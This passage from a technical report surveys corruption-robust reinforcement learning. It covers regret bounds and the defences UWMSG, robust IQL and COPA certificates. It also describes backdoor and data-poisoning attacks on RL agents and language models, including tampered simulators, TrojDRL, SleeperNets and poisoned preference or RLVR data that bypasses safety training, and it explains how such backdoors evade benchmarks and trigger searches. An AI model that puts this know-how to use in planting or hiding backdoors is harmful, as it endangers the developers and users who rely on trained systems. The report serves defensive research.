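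A better proof would not help much either. In the earlier construction, a strong adversary hides the only arm that gives a reward. With 100 arms and a corruption budget of 10,000, any learner has at least an even chance of regret above 490,000 in the first 500,000 rounds. For offline data, Zhang and colleagues conclude from their lower bound of order dHε that robustness is "fundamentally impossible" in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε. If we treat the 512 units in a network's last layer as features, d reaches 1/ε when about 0.2 per cent of the data is corrupted.

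The clean part of the bound is also large. With 100 features and a million steps, d√T is 100,000, and a factor of ln T raises it to about 1.4 million.

A learner that randomises over a fixed set of actions does better against a weak adversary, since √d·C∞ is only 100,000 in this example. But anyone who supplies the learner's simulator is a strong adversary, because they see each action before returning the next state.

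For preference data, Mandal and colleagues' best bound under partial coverage grows like d^1.5·√ε, where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of corrupted records. With 100 features and all other factors set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only if fewer than one record in a million is corrupted.

An algorithm can still work well when its regret bound is vacuous. The lower bounds come from problems with d unrelated arms, whereas real features usually overlap, so uncorrupted data about one situation can correct the estimates for another. Some deep reinforcement learning algorithms tolerate heavy corruption in experiments, but developers then have to rely on those experiments instead of the theorem.

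### Neural networks and the assumptions of the theorems

Robust learners for general function classes need a class with a low eluder dimension, a way to compute optimistic or pessimistic choices, and an uncertainty estimate that is never too small.

In the worst case, neural networks have a very large eluder dimension. In the earlier example of a hard class, exactly one of N actions has reward 1. A network with 20 inputs and 41 hidden units can represent a similar function, a narrow bump around any chosen point. If each input has ten distinguishable levels, the bump can be in 10²⁰ places, so the eluder dimension is at least of that order.

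Standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms also explore by simple rules. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps, explores only through that policy's randomness. Deep Q-networks (DQN) usually pick the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Neither plans a route to unfamiliar states, so both explore long chains of pages poorly.

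The offline theorem of Ye and colleagues also assumes that the function class contains the true values and that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. A developer has no practical way to check either assumption for a neural network. Ye and colleagues also note that practical algorithms seldom use the theorem's uncertainty bonus because it is unstable. Their deep version instead uses the spread of ten networks' estimates, which can understate the uncertainty if all ten make the same mistake.

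The attack studies below used standard learners such as PPO and DQN without any protection against corruption, so their results don't contradict the theorems. The studies show what attackers can change and what regret does not measure.

### Attacks that the theory does not model

The guarantees for most robust algorithms in this report cover only adversaries that change rewards or transitions. Against a strong adversary, these algorithms must also be given the corruption level C, which an attacker will not disclose.

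Recent attack research mostly concerns backdoors, behaviours that a trained agent shows only when a trigger signal appears in its input. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who publishes a tampered simulator. Many robot simulators receive an action and return a state, while the user's code calculates the reward, so this attacker can neither see nor change any reward.

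The attack still worked in three simulated control tasks, where the trigger appeared in 1 per cent of training steps and the trained agents took the attacker's chosen action in 92 to 99 per cent of triggered states. In four Atari games, the agents did so in at least 97 per cent of triggered states when the trigger appeared in 0.3 per cent of training steps. The researchers also transferred the policies to real robots. A wheeled robot normally crossed an intersection safely, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present. Another robot dropped the ball it was carrying to a table.

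If C counts only falsified rewards, it is zero for this attack. Wei and colleagues' Bellman count includes false transitions, but each one can add as much as H, the episode length. With episodes of 1,000 steps, 10,000 false transitions can add up to ten million. That is ten times the largest possible loss over a million steps, even before it is multiplied by the number of features.

An attack can bypass the training data. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes one from *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) that directly changes the parameters of a trained network. C is then zero, so a robust learner would have achieved its clean rate, but the deployed policy still has a backdoor.

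*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that an attacker can manipulate only part of what a physical robot's sensors report, although the paper's attack still succeeded on a real TurtleBot3.

A learner could limit how much each false reward adds to C by rejecting rewards outside their normal range. But *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a backdoor attack can be guaranteed to succeed even when all false rewards stay within that range, if the attacker can also manipulate actions.

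Attackers can falsify the preference data from which language models learn. *GREAT* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of this data was enough to steer a model's behaviour. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which 0.5 per cent was enough to plant a backdoor through direct preference optimisation, which tunes a model directly on preferred and rejected answers. *SAFER* also lists several defences, which filter the data by heuristics or by combining several models.

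Another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data could still make a model bypass its safety training when a trigger appeared.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and others (2025), in which an attacker who can only add records may need a large number of them to mislead the learner. The analysis and the experiments may both be right, because attaching one behaviour to a rare phrase probably takes much less data than changing the policy everywhere.

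### Low regret with a hidden behaviour

Regret from a harm depends on how often it occurs and how much reward is lost each time. Suppose a shop's policy is perfect except that it shows a fraudulent payment page to any visitor whose link contains a certain code. If the code never appears in a million test visits, regret over those visits is zero, but after launch an attacker can email links containing the code to thousands of customers.

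*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, using six Atari games. The attack placed a small mark in 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025 per cent) and altered the corresponding rewards. When the mark was present, the trained agents took the attacker's action 99 to 100 per cent of the time. In Breakout, a backdoored agent shown the mark lost a life after an average of 24 frames, compared with 723 for a normal agent. Without the mark, the backdoored agent averaged 660 frames and the normal agent 613, so the backdoor was not apparent in ordinary play.

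In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove that a policy can have zero regret and still contain a backdoor. They construct a tampered MDP that preserves each policy's value from every ordinary state. The best policy in the tampered MDP is therefore also optimal in the genuine one, but it takes the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears. Better optimisation makes the attack more reliable. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally.

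In experiments with driving, robot navigation, stock trading and games, the attack succeeded in every triggered state. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents earned at least 96.5 per cent of the returns of unpoisoned agents.

The last column of the next table gives the number of features at which dC reaches T if each marked step counts as one unit of corruption. Attacks with larger reward changes reach that point with fewer features.

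| Study and task | Steps marked | Attacker's action when the trigger is present | Return without the trigger, compared with an unpoisoned agent | Features at which dC = T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues, Atari games | 0.025% | 99–100% | About the same | 4,000 |
| Rathbun and colleagues (2024), Breakout | 0.001% | 100% | 100% | 100,000 |
| Rathbun and colleagues (2026), Breakout | 0.3% | 97.6% | 98% | 330 |
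| Rathbun and colleagues (2026), Half Cheetah | 1% | 92.4% | 94% | 100 |

With 512 features, dC is below T in the first two rows, ignoring constants. A regret bound could therefore be true and informative even if the agent did whatever the attacker wanted when it saw the trigger.

A corruption-robust learner would have the same difficulty. Medians, trimmed means and uncertainty weights all rely on correct data to outweigh false data, but all the data about triggered states is false. The offline bounds ignore these states because they count errors only in states the comparator policy visits.

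Benchmarks can miss such behaviour for the same reason. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training two language models with direct preference optimisation, with 10 per cent of the preference pairs poisoned to favour answers that were negative about AI. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all poisoned pairs, and the attack also succeeded more often on new prompts. Both models' benchmark scores still improved.

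Searching for the trigger is also unreliable. Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a method for reconstructing triggers in image classifiers. It found something close to the real trigger when the backdoor always led to the same action, but failed when the backdoor led to random actions. In language models, the trigger may not be a fixed phrase. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models in PoisonBench, a benchmark for poisoned preference data, often responded to variations of the trigger never seen in training.

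### Deep learners that borrow from the theory

Some ideas from the theory improve deep learners even though the theorems don't apply to them. Ye and colleagues turned uncertainty weighting into a deep offline learner called UWMSG, which trains ten value networks and gives less weight to records on which the networks disagree. In theory, the threshold for reducing weights depends on the total corruption ζ, but in the experiments they tuned the threshold.

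The published experiments compared UWMSG with three deep offline learners on three simulated robots: Half Cheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Either the rewards or the transitions in the training data were corrupted, randomly or adversarially. This gave twelve tests, each run with ten random seeds. The table averages the published returns.

| Learner | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption | All twelve tests |
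|---|---|---|---|
| UWMSG | 2,888 | 1,537 | 2,213 |
| MSG (the same method without the weights) | 1,728 | 439 | 1,084 |
| EDAC | 1,204 | 56 | 630 |
| SAC-N | 1,245 | −30 | 607 |

The paper reports that the weights raise the average return by 104 per cent. About two thirds of the gain comes from Half Cheetah, where returns are largest. On the other two robots, the improvement is about 53 per cent. The results also vary a lot between seeds. For example, with random transition errors on Half Cheetah, UWMSG averaged 1,425 with a standard deviation of 1,660.

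Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, began by testing which existing learners were robust. They added random noise to the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30 per cent of the records. Pessimistic learners such as EDAC and MSG did badly. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the actions in the data, lost only 0.4 per cent of its performance on average, but it takes no account of future rewards.

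Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates how much better each recorded action was than the average action in its state, and imitates the better ones more strongly. It withstood corrupted states, actions and rewards, but not corrupted next states, which occasionally produced extreme target values in the regression for the value network.

The researchers therefore made three changes to IQL:

1. They rescaled all observations to a common range.
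2. They replaced the squared error in the value regression with the Huber loss.
3. They trained several value networks and used a low quantile of their estimates, because the usual minimum of two networks was unstable when next states were false.

Robust IQL reportedly performed well under all four kinds of corruption, although the results of the study of sharpness-aware minimisation are less encouraging for false observations.

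Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much corruption lowers the value of IQL's policy. Apart from ordinary imitation error, it is

2R/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N),

where rewards lie between −R and R, M measures coverage, ζ is the total corruption and N is the number of records. With R = 1, M = 1, γ = 0.99 and average corruption of 0.01 per record, the bound is 2,000, while the values of two policies can differ by at most 200. The bound is informative only when average corruption is below 0.0001 per record. It explains why imitation helps, but not how well IQL did when 30 per cent of the records were noisy.

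### Certificates for individual decisions

A certificate for a trained policy can guarantee its action in one particular state, which a regret bound cannot do. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, present the first method for producing such certificates for offline reinforcement learning with poisoned data:

1. The developer divides the recorded episodes into many parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the episode itself.
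2. An ordinary offline learner trains a separate policy on each part.
3. In every state, the policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing one episode affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 50 policies vote on whether a car should brake, with 36 in favour and 14 against. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 22 by at most 2, so the car will still brake after any ten additions or removals. Replacing an episode counts as one removal and one addition, so the certificate covers five replaced episodes.

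The certificate requires no linear model, eluder dimension or valid uncertainty estimate. It also applies when a trigger is present, because the policies vote in a triggered state as they do in any other. But it only guarantees the same action that a policy trained on clean data would take, and that action may be bad in an unfamiliar state.

The votes are often closest in the states that matter most, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong. Wu and colleagues therefore also count the votes from recent states. If the lead is 2 in the current state and 30 in each of the previous three, with the same action ahead each time, the total lead is 92. One poisoned policy can reduce it by at most 8, so the agent tolerates 11 poisoned policies instead of none. This works when good actions stay the same from step to step, but it can delay the agent's reaction when they change.

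COPA can also give a lower bound on the policy's total reward by working out which actions the adversary could cause in each state. It can compute this bound exactly for simple voting. When the votes come from a fixed number of recent states, finding the exact bound is NP-complete, so COPA uses a looser one. In tests with three environments and three learning algorithms, the size of the certificates depended heavily on the environment and the algorithm, and combining votes over time improved them considerably.

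COPA can certify against fewer changes than half the number of parts, and replacing an episode counts as two changes. To certify against 100 replaced episodes out of 10,000, the developer would need more than 400 parts, and each policy would have to learn from about 25 episodes. An attacker who alters one step in each of many episodes can exceed this limit with very little data. If the attacker placed 20,000 marked steps, one in each of 20,000 recorded episodes, certification would need more than 80,000 parts.

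### What a designer can still use

Even a vacuous bound can help a developer decide how to collect data. Comparing ε with 1/d shows how much influence any single source should have. If 200 people supply equal shares of the preference data and one of them is dishonest, ε is 0.005, and with 100 features dε is already 0.5. Counting sources this way also gives the developer an upper limit on ε, which offline learners need to know when coverage is partial.

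In the tabular case, Zhang and colleagues' full-coverage result is informative only if ε is smaller than the share of the rarest state–action pair. Doubling that share halves the harm the adversary can do there, but doubling the whole dataset doesn't reduce the harm if the adversary's share stays the same. A developer worried about poisoning would therefore benefit from collecting more data about rare situations.

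A developer who does not know the corruption level can still use uncertainty weighting with a threshold of order 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes, as Ye and colleagues suggest.

Current research relaxes some of the premises. Yang and colleagues allow for false states and actions, which affect their bound only through a logarithm. The bounds for the sparse offline learner of Tran and colleagues depend mostly on the number of relevant features instead of d, so they are less likely to be vacuous. *Plan2Cleanse* proposes a defence that uses planning after the agent is deployed, so it could also help against backdoors that an attacker planted without changing the data.

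Other protections have to come from outside the learning algorithm. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues recommended isolating training systems and actively detecting attacks. In a later study, they found no existing defence that directly applies to a malicious simulator, partly because many defences need clean data for comparison and the simulator supplies all the data. As an immediate precaution, they recommended open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can inspect, although inspection may still miss tampering.
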